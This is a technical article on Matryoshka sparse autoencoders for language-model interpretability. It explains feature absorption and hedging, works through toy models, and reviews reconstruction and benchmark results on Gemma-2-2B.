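# Reconstruction cost and distorted early latents in Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

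## Background: sparse autoencoders, nested prefixes and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each dictionary entry will match one concept the model uses. A Matryoshka SAE sorts its dictionary from general to specific. The first few thousand entries must reconstruct the model's activity on their own, as must a larger set that contains them, and so on up to the whole dictionary, with each set inside the next like Russian dolls. The nesting protects general concepts from a fault common in ordinary SAEs, but the full dictionary reconstructs somewhat less accurately and the earliest entries are slightly distorted.

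### What an SAE computes

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector for each token, called the activation. Researchers usually assume that the model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, called a *feature*, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the features present. Models seem to have far more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap a little and single coordinates of the vector have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to recover the directions from the activations, without labels.

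It does so in two steps. For an activation $x$, an encoder computes how strongly each of the $m$ dictionary entries, or *latents*, fires, and a decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training does not guarantee that the SAE's latents match the model's features.

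Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping few latents active. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A larger L0 nearly always allows a smaller error, so comparing two SAEs' reconstructions means little unless their L0 is equal, a condition called matched sparsity. Early SAEs added a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. This penalty also shrinks the activations of the latents that do fire, and researchers have to find the L0 they want by trial and error.

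*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the $B \times K$ largest strengths in a batch of $B$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. With 2,048 tokens and $K = 40$, for example, the SAE keeps 81,920 strengths. The number of active latents can vary between tokens. On the small language model GPT-2, some tokens had only one and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from many batches replaces the ranking, so a token's result no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. Because $K$ directly sets the average number of active latents per token, BatchTopK makes it easy to match sparsity across SAEs.

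### How sparsity damages general features

Every comma is a punctuation mark, so if a model has a feature for "punctuation" and another for "comma", the second fires only when the first does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. They proved that with such a pair, the training objective of a flat SAE (one trained only on the reconstruction from all its latents) favors misrepresenting the parent.

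Their argument also applies to punctuation. Let the two features be perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$ of length 1, so that a comma produces $x = p + c$ and any other punctuation mark produces $x = p$. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs both cases perfectly, but two latents are active on every comma. Now suppose the comma latent outputs $p + c$ by itself and the punctuation latent doesn't fire on commas. The reconstruction is still perfect, with only one latent active on each comma. If 4% of tokens were commas and 6% were other punctuation marks, the average number of active latents per token would fall from 0.14 to 0.10. This is *absorption*, in which the parent latent (here, punctuation) stops firing where the child latent (comma) fires, because the child's decoder direction already contains the parent's.

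Training can also get there gradually. Take encoder directions $p - \delta c$ and $c$, with decoder directions $p$ and $c + \delta p$, and let $\delta$ rise from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a comma the punctuation latent fires at strength $1-\delta$ and the comma latent at 1, and together they write

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

whatever the value of $\delta$. The squared error stays at zero throughout, while the summed strengths fall from 2 to 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the training loss. The proof does let the comma latent's decoder direction grow longer at no charge. If the SAE holds that direction at length 1, as many do, the latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ and the saving per comma shrinks from 1 to about 0.59, which is still a saving. A BatchTopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but it can spend each freed place in the quota on some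 other latent, so the pressure survives in a different form. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs with a fixed quota per token as well.

They also traced a case in a real model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B. One SAE for it had a latent that appeared to fire on tokens starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Setting that latent to zero made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, but this effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent. Someone who looked only at the S latent's strongest examples would have seen a clean concept and missed the gap. Such gaps were more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. In what is called feature splitting, a flat SAE can also lose the parent latent entirely, keeping separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks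 but none for punctuation.

The strict parent-child relationship is an idealisation. When Chanin and colleagues let the child fire without its parent 5% of the time in a toy model, the parent latent's strength still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 wherever both features were present. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that on first letters, the standard test case, none of the absorbing latents was a true child of the latent it displaced. The two latents overlapped, and the SAE used the more specific one on the tokens they shared. The comma and punctuation example is therefore best read as the simplest case of a broader problem with features that tend to occur together.

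### The Matryoshka loss

Noa Nabeshima on one side, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda on the other, proposed the same remedy separately in December 2024, under the same name. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, published it jointly. The method fixes a set $\mathcal{M}$ of *prefix* sizes, the largest being the whole dictionary, and adds up one reconstruction error for each:

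$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m} f_{1:m}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}\right) \right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $1{:}m$ means the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a small term that revives latents which have stopped firing. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full size, the formula describes a flat SAE. For Gemma-2-2B the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so the first 2,048 latents were used in all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 in only one. A variant draws the prefix sizes at random for every batch, but fixed sizes did slightly better in the paper's tests.

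In the comma example, suppose the punctuation latent is in the smallest prefix and the comma latent is not. If the punctuation latent does not fire on commas, the smallest prefix leaves all of $p + c$ unexplained, a squared error of 2. If it fires, only $c$ is unexplained and the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds one unit of error per comma in every prefix that lacks the comma latent, a penalty absent from the flat loss. This protection depends on the order in which the latents enter the prefixes. When parent and child latents enter at the same prefix size, no term in the sum includes one without the other, and absorption can occur as before.

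The encoder runs once per token, and the BatchTopK quota applies once across the whole dictionary. Each prefix uses only the active latents it contains, so a short prefix has a lower L0 than the full SAE. In one Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of those 32. Using five prefixes increased training time by about half.

### The scores

Most of the scores in this literature come from *SAEBench*, a test suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled because they distrusted reconstruction as the only guide to SAE quality. An SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in principle reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, without explaining anything.

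Reconstruction is measured in two ways. *Variance explained* is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of squared error to total variance. It weights each direction by its variance, whether or not the model uses that direction. *Downstream loss* addresses this weakness. The experimenter replaces the original activation with the reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and records the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the actual next token. SAEBench rescales the result so that 1 means the loss is the same as with the original activation and 0 means it is the same as with a vector of zeros.

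The *absorption rate* is measured on first letters, because every word's first letter is known. For each letter, the test trains a logistic-regression probe (a simple linear classifier) on the model's activations and finds the latents that best track the letter. It then looks for tokens where the probe is right, the main latents fail to fire and another latent supplies the letter's direction. Chanin and colleagues divided the number of such tokens by the number the probe got right. Their version misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction, so SAEBench measures what fraction of the letter's direction comes from absorbing latents. Lower is better, although SAEBench's charts show 1 minus the score. The test covers only one family of concepts, but it seems to detect the intended fault. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and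 Neuron Interpretation* reports that the rate correlated at 0.95 with the share of tokens on which a different letter-related latent fired in the parent's place, and at only 0.15 with the parent's plain failure rate.

*Sparse probing* measures whether one or a few latents capture a known concept. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or the profession in a biography, the test picks the $k$ latents (usually $k = 1$) whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a classifier on only those latents, and reports its accuracy. *Automated interpretability* doesn't need a list of concepts. A language model reads passages that activate a latent, writes a description of the latent, and uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

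*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier, trained for instance on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that it relies on gender as well as profession. The experimenter sets to zero the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

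Each $A$ is a classifier's accuracy at telling the professions apart, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If accuracy rises from 60% to 81% and the ideal is 95%, the score is 0.6. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) works with several classes and needs no built-in bias. It removes the latents tied to one class, say dentists. The score is the drop in the dentist classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes' classifiers. A high score means the SAE keeps the classes in separate latents.

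These scores are not equally reliable. Chanin (2026), a co-author of the suite, audited most of it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using SCR and TPP at all. On synthetic data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP in its standard setting had almost no correlation with true quality. When the test removed 500 latents, both scores got worse the longer an SAE trained. Sparse probing was the most reliable, especially in a newer version with 113 datasets. Chanin left out the absorption rate because it is meant to diagnose one specific fault rather than measure overall quality.

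One of the audit's checks, which matters particularly for Matryoshka SAEs, was to shuffle an SAE's decoder directions among its latents. This barely changed the sparse probing and automated interpretability scores, because both tests depend only on when latents fire. They therefore cannot detect a latent that writes the wrong direction.

### The two costs

At equal L0, a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs less accurately than a flat one. It activates two latents on a comma where a flat SAE with feature absorption activates one, which leaves one fewer active latent for other features. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and a flat BatchTopK SAE explained 72%.

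The other drawback is that early latents do not match single features. In the smallest prefix, a comma leaves an error of 1 even when the punctuation latent fires, because no latent there adds $c$ to the reconstruction. Tilting the punctuation latent's decoder direction slightly towards $c$ reduces that error. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this effect hedging. The tilted latent then also adds some of $c$ to the reconstruction of every full stop and question mark.

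## Gemma-2-2B: how much reconstruction is lost

A Matryoshka SAE and a flat SAE of the same width and L0 have the same components and differ only in their training loss. The form of that loss determines which can reconstruct better, but measuring the difference requires experiments, most of which use Gemma-2-2B.

### Why nesting should cost something

Write $\theta$ for all the weights of an SAE, $R_m(\theta)$ for the average squared error left by its first $m$ latents, and $M$ for the full width. Flat training looks for the weights $\theta_F$ that minimise $R_M$. Matryoshka training looks for the weights $\theta_N$ that minimise the sum of $R_m$ over all the prefix sizes, the last of which is $M$. No weights have a lower full-width error than $\theta_F$, so

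$$R_M(\theta_N) \ge R_M(\theta_F)$$

and the two sides are equal only if $\theta_N$ also minimises $R_M$. That can happen. Reordering the latents of a flat SAE doesn't change its output, so every flat optimum comes in many orderings, and nesting is free if one of them also minimises the prefix errors.

The loss at full width also has a ceiling. The weights $\theta_N$ have the lowest summed error of any weights, including $\theta_F$, so the smaller prefixes must together gain at least as much as the full dictionary gives up:

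$$R_M(\theta_N) - R_M(\theta_F) \;\le\; \sum_{m<M}\bigl[R_m(\theta_F) - R_m(\theta_N)\bigr]$$

The main Gemma-2-2B experiment uses four smaller prefixes, so an improvement of one unit in each can offset a loss of up to four units at full width. Both inequalities apply to the best possible weights. Gradient descent only approaches these, so a Matryoshka SAE can still outperform a flat SAE that was trained too briefly.

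Absorption is the main reason to think that nesting worsens reconstruction in practice. Suppose a token's activation is the sum of ten perpendicular features of length 1, so its squared length is 10. Four of the features form two parent-child pairs, and the other six are unrelated. A flat SAE can represent each pair with a single latent, so it reconstructs the whole activation with 8 active latents. In a Matryoshka SAE with the parents in the smallest prefix and the children outside it, the parent latents have to fire as well, so the same reconstruction takes 10. If the limit is 8 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE captures 8 of the 10 units of squared length and the flat SAE captures all of them.

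The gap depends on how many latents can be active. With a limit of 4, the flat SAE captures 6 units and the nested one captures 4, again a difference of 2. With a limit of 9, they capture 10 and 9, and with 10 or more, both reconstruct perfectly. So the gap should close as L0 grows, because the active latents that absorption frees up matter less when there are enough for every feature. At a fixed L0, the gap should widen as the dictionary grows, because a wider flat SAE has room for more latents that combine a child with its parent.

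The loss in this example is larger than it would be on a real token, because the example gives all features equal strength and a BatchTopK SAE drops the weakest latents first. If two of the six unrelated features had strength 0.3 instead of 1, the total squared length would be 8.18. The nested SAE would drop those two features and miss 0.18 units, or 2.2% of the total. A user could also keep the reconstruction fixed and accept less sparsity, by allowing the nested SAE 10 active latents where the flat one has 8.

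### The measured gap

Bussmann and colleagues trained their main SAEs on the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) at layer 12, near the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Every SAE had 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection, in about 244,000 steps with batches of 2,048 tokens. They trained one Matryoshka SAE with five prefixes at each of five L0 values: 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The flat SAEs came from the SAEBench suite and were trained on the same data, in the same order, with the same settings. The Matryoshka SAEs also used the BatchTopK rule, so comparing them with the suite's BatchTopK SAEs isolates the effect of the nested loss terms.

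At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE explained 72%, so the Matryoshka SAE's squared error was about 7% larger. Both percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the gap could be anywhere between one and three points. With one SAE per setting, it is also unknown how much the gap would vary between training runs. Still, the Matryoshka SAEs consistently explained less variance than the BatchTopK ones across the L0 range, as the inequality predicts, and Bussmann and colleagues wrote that they would have been surprised to see no loss.

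Downstream loss depends more on L0. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE at the same layer and width, using SAEBench's rescaled loss on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens. Below an L0 of 100 the scores clearly differed, with BatchTopK best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Apart from Matryoshka, these types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Between 100 and 500 the differences shrank, and all the types except P-anneal and ReLU performed about equally well. Bussmann and colleagues also found the Matryoshka SAEs' downstream loss comparable to that of the other types, especially at larger L0. The two papers share authors, training code and flat SAEs, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

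Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 4,000 and 16,000 latents. Downstream scores, averaged over L0 values between 40 and 200, generally rose with width for every SAE type, including Matryoshka. Both papers present the width and L0 results as curves, so 70% versus 72% is the only exact comparison. In their notes on the SAEBench 1.0 release, Karvonen and colleagues add that Matryoshka SAEs differed most clearly from the rest at the largest width, including in their slightly worse reconstruction, which fits the prediction from absorption. Reconstruction trends were similar on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model.

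Bussmann and colleagues write that the gap in downstream loss disappears with more training, larger L0 and larger dictionaries. The claim about dictionary size is harder to reconcile with the above. The evidence for L0 is good. The evidence for training comes from two sets of runs at the same layer and width. After 200 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs still had a lower downstream loss than the standard Matryoshka SAEs, but after 500 million the two were close except at low L0. This suggests that part of the early gap comes from slower learning under the nested loss.

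The evidence on dictionary size is weak. In the same 200-million-token experiments, Bussmann and colleagues found that differences between variants were more pronounced at 65,536 latents than at about 16,000. Their other evidence on size comes from the prefixes of a single Matryoshka SAE, where the gap in downstream loss narrowed as they used more of the dictionary. But a longer prefix also has a higher L0, which alone could narrow the gap. Nobody has shown that a wider Matryoshka SAE comes closer to its flat counterpart at a fixed L0, and the argument from absorption is a reason to expect the opposite.

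The gap may also fail to close at high L0 on smaller models. Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on a model trained only on chess games, scoring how well the latents recover the board position. The Matryoshka SAEs did as well as other types up to an L0 of about 150, then fell slightly behind. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this is partly because 150 active latents is a lot for a model whose activations have only 512 dimensions. The board score is not a downstream loss, but the result is a reminder that what counts as a high L0 depends on the model.

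### Whether similar downstream loss means better features

Bussmann and colleagues suggest, based on the lower variance explained and similar downstream loss, that Matryoshka SAEs may be learning "more meaningful features" that better capture the model's own representations. Other explanations fit the results at least as well.

Downstream loss depends only on the reconstructed activation, not on how the SAE divides it among latents. With or without absorption, the contributions of the latents active on a comma add up to $p + c$, so the rest of the language model receives the same vector and makes the same predictions. Downstream loss therefore cannot show whether an SAE has avoided absorption.

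It could support a narrower claim, that the variance a Matryoshka SAE misses lies mostly in directions that later layers hardly use. Such an SAE might well lose rare details while keeping the broad features that matter for most predictions. But small disagreements between the two measures are common for SAEs of any type. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found a correlation of about 0.8 between unexplained variance and downstream loss in their Gemma-2-2B experiments. Squaring 0.8 gives 0.64, so about a third of the variation in one measure is not linearly explained by the other.

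A loss of two points of variance may also be too small to show up. The website Neuronpedia publishes scores for many SAEs. One of its pages, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, covers a flat JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents at the same layer, from Google's Gemma Scope collection. This SAE explains 75% of the variance. The language model's cross-entropy loss is 2.94 with the original activations, 3.05 with the SAE's reconstructions and 12.44 with zeros in their place, which gives a rescaled score of

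$$\frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} \approx 0.99$$

So an SAE can miss a quarter of the variance and lose only about 1% of the score. Replacing the activation with zeros damages the model so much that any reasonable reconstruction looks nearly perfect by comparison. The raw increase of 0.11 in cross-entropy loss is more informative. It corresponds to a rise of about 12% in the model's perplexity (its effective number of equally likely next tokens). If that increase were spread evenly over the 25 missing points of variance, two points would account for about 0.009 of the loss and 0.001 of the rescaled score. This estimate is rough because it uses the rate from a different type of SAE and assumes that loss rises linearly with missing variance. Still, it shows that near this level of accuracy, a Matryoshka SAE could look as good downstream as a flat one even if its features were no better.

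The pattern across L0 is also evidence against the inference that better features explain the similar downstream loss. Above an L0 of 100, the TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs also caught up with BatchTopK, though none of them has nested prefixes. The same cause presumably acts on Matryoshka SAEs too. Most likely, extra latents add little once an SAE has many active ones. Karvonen and colleagues found the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and concept scores mainly at L0 values between 40 and 200, and often found none above 200. If better features were responsible for the similar loss, the similarity should appear first at the L0 values where the features are better. Instead, the downstream gap is most visible below 100 and closes as L0 rises.

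A fairer test would lower the L0 of the BatchTopK SAE until it also explained 70% of the variance, then compare downstream losses. A lower loss for the Matryoshka SAE would show that its errors fall in less important directions, though the comparison would also have to account for the BatchTopK SAE's lower L0. The claim that individual latents match the model's features has to be tested on the latents themselves.

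### Training time

Both SAEs in the main comparison trained on 500 million tokens, but the five prefixes made the Matryoshka SAE's training take about 50% longer. In the same time, the flat SAE could have trained on about 750 million tokens, which would probably have widened the gap only a little. Karvonen and colleagues tracked TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents during training and found that most of the improvement in many scores came within the first 50 million tokens. However, they warn that larger dictionaries may benefit more from longer training.

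Peter and Søgaard measured a smaller overhead, with each training step taking about 1.25 times as long. They used three prefixes and a decoding routine that multiplies only the active latents. At high sparsity, encoding takes about six times as much compute as decoding, and all the prefixes share one encoding pass. Their routine repeated some of the decoding for each prefix, so a better implementation could be faster.

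A Matryoshka SAE can still save training time for someone who would otherwise train several SAEs of different sizes. The five prefixes in the main Gemma-2-2B experiment would contain 118,784 latents in total if they were separate dictionaries. If computing time grows in proportion to width, training all five separately takes about 1.8 times as long as training the largest one alone. Training one Matryoshka SAE takes 1.5 times as long as training the largest one, or about a sixth less time than training all five. For Peter and Søgaard's three sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, the corresponding figures are 1.75 and 1.25. These savings are useful only if the prefixes are good enough to replace separately trained SAEs.

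### Prefixes as small dictionaries

A user can discard all latents after a chosen prefix and keep a smaller SAE. The smaller SAE takes less compute to run, since halving the number of latents halves the work of encoding, and it has fewer latents to inspect. How good the prefix looks depends heavily on what it is compared with.

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka prefixes with flat BatchTopK SAEs trained separately, each with the same number of latents and the same L0 as its prefix. They used the Matryoshka SAE whose first 2,304 latents supply 22 of the 32 active ones. Its next three prefixes had 4,608, 9,216 and 18,432 latents and L0 values of 25, 27 and 29, so the second half of its 36,864 latents supplied only 3 active ones. The BatchTopK SAEs explained more variance. They also had better downstream loss at small sizes, but this advantage shrank as the prefixes grew.

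The earlier inequality also applies here. A prefix of $m$ latents is itself an SAE of width $m$, and a separately trained SAE of that width and L0 could have exactly the same weights. The best separately trained SAE must therefore reconstruct at least as well as the prefix, which is also used in the larger reconstructions. The prefix's L0 is a by-product of training, because a single quota of active latents covers the whole dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues note that no one has tried setting the number of active latents for each group explicitly.

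Peter and Søgaard compared prefixes with pruned flat SAEs on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents for every token, and trained them on 50 million tokens. The largest dictionaries had 65,536 latents, with 64, 128, 256 or 512 active per token. To prune a flat SAE, they ranked its latents by mean squared activation and kept the highest. This works reasonably well because a small share of latents accounts for most of the total squared activation. Over the middle of the ranking, mean squared activation fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27, so doubling the rank cut the value by half or slightly more. When they shortened a dictionary, they reduced the number of active latents in proportion.

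At every size tested, the Matryoshka prefixes had lower reconstruction error and lower downstream loss than the flat SAE pruned from the same starting width. They also better preserved the distances between different tokens' activations. Ranking the Matryoshka SAE's latents by mean squared activation improved its shortened versions further, because training with three fixed prefixes orders the groups but not the latents within each group. At full width, the Matryoshka SAEs closely tracked the flat ones in both reconstruction and downstream loss. This gap was smaller than on layer 12, which may be due to the higher L0, fewer prefixes, shorter training or different layer, all of which changed at once.

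Peter and Søgaard also trained flat SAEs at the smaller sizes, and their result seems to conflict with that of Bussmann and colleagues. The first 16,384 latents of the large Matryoshka SAE reconstructed better than a flat SAE of that size, and so did the best 16,384 latents of the large flat SAE. If width and L0 are equal, the small flat SAE could have had the same weights as either of these, so it cannot have reached its optimum. Its 50 million training tokens were apparently too few under these settings; Bussmann and colleagues' main runs used ten times as many. The result is useful to someone with a small training budget, but it doesn't show that a prefix can beat a fully trained SAE of the same size.

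The starting width also matters. A flat SAE with 32,768 latents, pruned to 16,384 or 10,000, did better than both the Matryoshka SAE and the flat SAE pruned from 65,536. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting. A wider flat dictionary splits a general feature among more latents, so keeping only the most active ones discards part of the feature. This is a better explanation for the wider flat SAE's result than for the Matryoshka prefix's, since the prefix should be less affected by splitting.

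| Alternative to a Matryoshka prefix | Source | How the prefix compares |
|---|---|---|
| Flat BatchTopK SAE trained at the same width and L0 | Bussmann and colleagues | Explains less variance |
| Flat TopK SAE trained at 16,384 latents on 50 million tokens | Peter and Søgaard | Reconstructs better |
| Flat TopK SAE pruned from the same starting width | Peter and Søgaard | Reconstructs better |
| Flat TopK SAE pruned from 32,768 latents, against a prefix of 65,536 | Peter and Søgaard | Reconstructs less well |

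Peter and Søgaard also concluded that pruned flat SAEs are more interpretable. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a description of each sampled latent and then predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. The Matryoshka SAE scored below the flat TopK SAEs and about level with Gemma Scope's. The deficit was slight in an easier test, where Llama only had to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

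For small dictionaries, this evidence is indirect. Peter and Søgaard did not score the pruned SAEs separately, because pruning leaves each remaining latent unchanged. They relied on the scores of the full flat SAEs instead. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the mean correlation was 0.74 for the smallest prefix and 0.57 at the outermost level, so someone who keeps only the smallest prefix keeps the most interpretable part of that SAE. That user needs to know how those latents compare with the most active latents of a flat SAE, and averages over whole dictionaries don't show this.

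The comma example shows why pruning and separate training give such different standards for reconstruction. As before, 4% of tokens are commas, with activation $p + c$, and 6% are other punctuation marks, with activation $p$. In a flat SAE with full absorption, one latent writes $p + c$ on commas and another writes $p$ on the other marks. Suppose we prune one of them. Dropping the comma latent leaves an error of 2 on 4% of tokens, an average of 0.08. Dropping the punctuation latent leaves an error of 1 on 6% of tokens, an average of 0.06. If decoder directions have length 1, the comma latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ and has the larger mean squared activation, so Peter and Søgaard's ranking would keep it. That gives the lower error, but the pruned SAE then has no latent that fires on a full stop.

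An SAE trained from the start with a single latent can do much better, because that latent can fire on every punctuation mark and write a direction between $p$ and $p + c$. The best such direction leaves an average error of 0.020. A Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of one and two latents, trained to minimise both errors together, leaves 0.023 in the first prefix. This is slightly more than separate training leaves and well under half of what pruning leaves. The Matryoshka SAE's first latent cannot include as much of $c$, because on a full stop any component along $c$ is error and the comma latent does not fire to correct it. It still includes some, which adds an average error of 0.005 at full width, where a flat SAE with the same two latents reaches zero.

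## One latent and two features: how a parent latent takes in part of its child

If an SAE has a punctuation latent but no comma latent, the punctuation latent reconstructs best when its decoder direction lies between $p$ and $p+c$. A latent hedges when it lowers squared error by mixing in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso study this effect in the smallest setting where it can occur, an SAE with one latent and data with two features. This toy model can be solved by hand, and the solution shows how large the mixture is and what controls it.

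### The best direction for a single latent

As before, $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The parent fires alone with probability $P_p$, both features fire with probability $P_{pc}$, and otherwise the activation is zero. The latent has no bias and is tied, which means that its encoder and decoder share one direction $\ell$ of length 1. It fires at strength $\ell\cdot x$ and writes $(\ell\cdot x)\,\ell$, the projection of $x$ onto $\ell$. A separate encoder direction would not help here, since no other strength brings the reconstruction closer to $x$ along a given decoder direction. By Pythagoras, the squared error is

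$$\|x-(\ell\cdot x)\,\ell\|^2=\|x\|^2-(\ell\cdot x)^2$$

The average of $\|x\|^2$ doesn't depend on the latent, so training has to maximise the average of $(\ell\cdot x)^2$. That average equals $\ell^\top M\,\ell$, where $M$ is the average of $xx^\top$. This is the uncentred second-moment matrix, "uncentred" because nobody has subtracted the mean activation first. With $p$ and $c$ as the axes,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}P_p+P_{pc} & P_{pc}\\ P_{pc} & P_{pc}\end{pmatrix}$$

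The best $\ell$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue. It equals $p$ only if the off-diagonal entries of $M$ are zero, which happens only if the child never fires.

Take $P_p = 0.3$ and $P_{pc} = 0.1$, one of the two settings for which *Feature Hedging* plots the loss. The eigenvalues are about 0.430 and 0.070, and the best latent is

$$\ell\approx 0.957\,p+0.290\,c$$

The average squared length of the activations is 0.5, so a latent pointing exactly at the parent leaves an average error of 0.100, and the mixed latent leaves $0.500-0.430=0.070$.

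| Features present | Probability | Pure latent writes | Error | Mixed latent writes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.3 | $p$ | 0 | $0.92p+0.28c$ | 0.084 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | $p$ | 1 | $1.19p+0.36c$ | 0.445 |
| Average | | | 0.100 | | 0.070 |

When only the parent fires, the latent still adds 0.28 of the absent child to the reconstruction. This produces many small errors but fewer large ones, which lowers the total squared error because squaring gives large errors more weight.

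Writing $\ell=\cos\theta\,p+\sin\theta\,c$ makes the bargain explicit. The average error is

$$P_p\sin^2\theta+P_{pc}\,(1-\sin 2\theta),\qquad\text{which is smallest when}\qquad \tan 2\theta=\frac{2P_{pc}}{P_p}$$

Near $\theta=0$, a small tilt raises the squared error by about $\theta^2$ when the parent fires alone and lowers it by about $2\theta$ when both fire. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rare the child is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, proved a general version for tied SAEs with any number of latents. If the limit on active latents ever excludes a feature that is present while some other latent fires, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error, so starting training there does not prevent the distortion. The slope of the error away from the correct dictionary is −2 times the probability of that event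 times the average product of the two features' strengths. In the toy model this gives $-2\times0.1=-0.2$.

*Feature Hedging* checks the effect by plotting the expected loss as the latent moves from $p$ to $c$ through the directions $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha c$, rescaled to length 1. When the parent fires alone with probability 0.3 and with the child with probability 0.1, the curve has a single minimum between $\alpha=0$, the parent, and $\alpha=0.5$, the equal mixture $p+c$. The formula puts this minimum at $\alpha=0.23$. A second curve swaps the probabilities, so the child accompanies the parent three times out of four. Its minimum should be at $\alpha=0.46$, almost at the equal mixture, and the average error falls from 0.300 for the pure latent to 0.046.

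They also added a penalty of 0.1 times the latent's strength and reported that the minimum did not move. The calculated shift is less than 0.2 degrees. Near the optimum, changing the direction hardly changes the average strength, so the penalty has little effect on which direction is best.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rare parent is as distorted as a common one if its child accompanies it in the same fraction of cases. In the comma example, where 4% of tokens are commas and 6% are other punctuation marks, the best single latent is exactly $(2p+c)/\sqrt5$. It gives the error of 0.020 found earlier and reconstructs a full stop as $0.8p+0.4c$.

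The latent takes in more of the child when the child fires more strongly than it does in the equal-strength case. If the child fires at strength 2 instead of 1, still with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the best latent points exactly halfway between $p$ and $c$, although the parent is present four times as often as the child. This happens because squared error grows with the square of a feature's strength, so leaving out a strong child adds a lot of error even if the child is rare.

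### Four ways for two features to occur together

Hedging can occur without a strict hierarchy. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and varied how the features depended on each other. These SAEs had decoder biases and learned their encoder and decoder directions separately. The latent tracked one feature, called the main feature here, and the other feature had no latent. The main feature fired 25% of the time in every case.

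| Relationship | Missing feature fires when main is present | Missing feature fires when main is absent | What the latent learned | Stronger sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Main feature only | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Main plus some of the missing feature | Doesn't help |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Main plus some of the missing feature | Can remove the mixture |
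| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Main minus some of the missing feature | Doesn't help |

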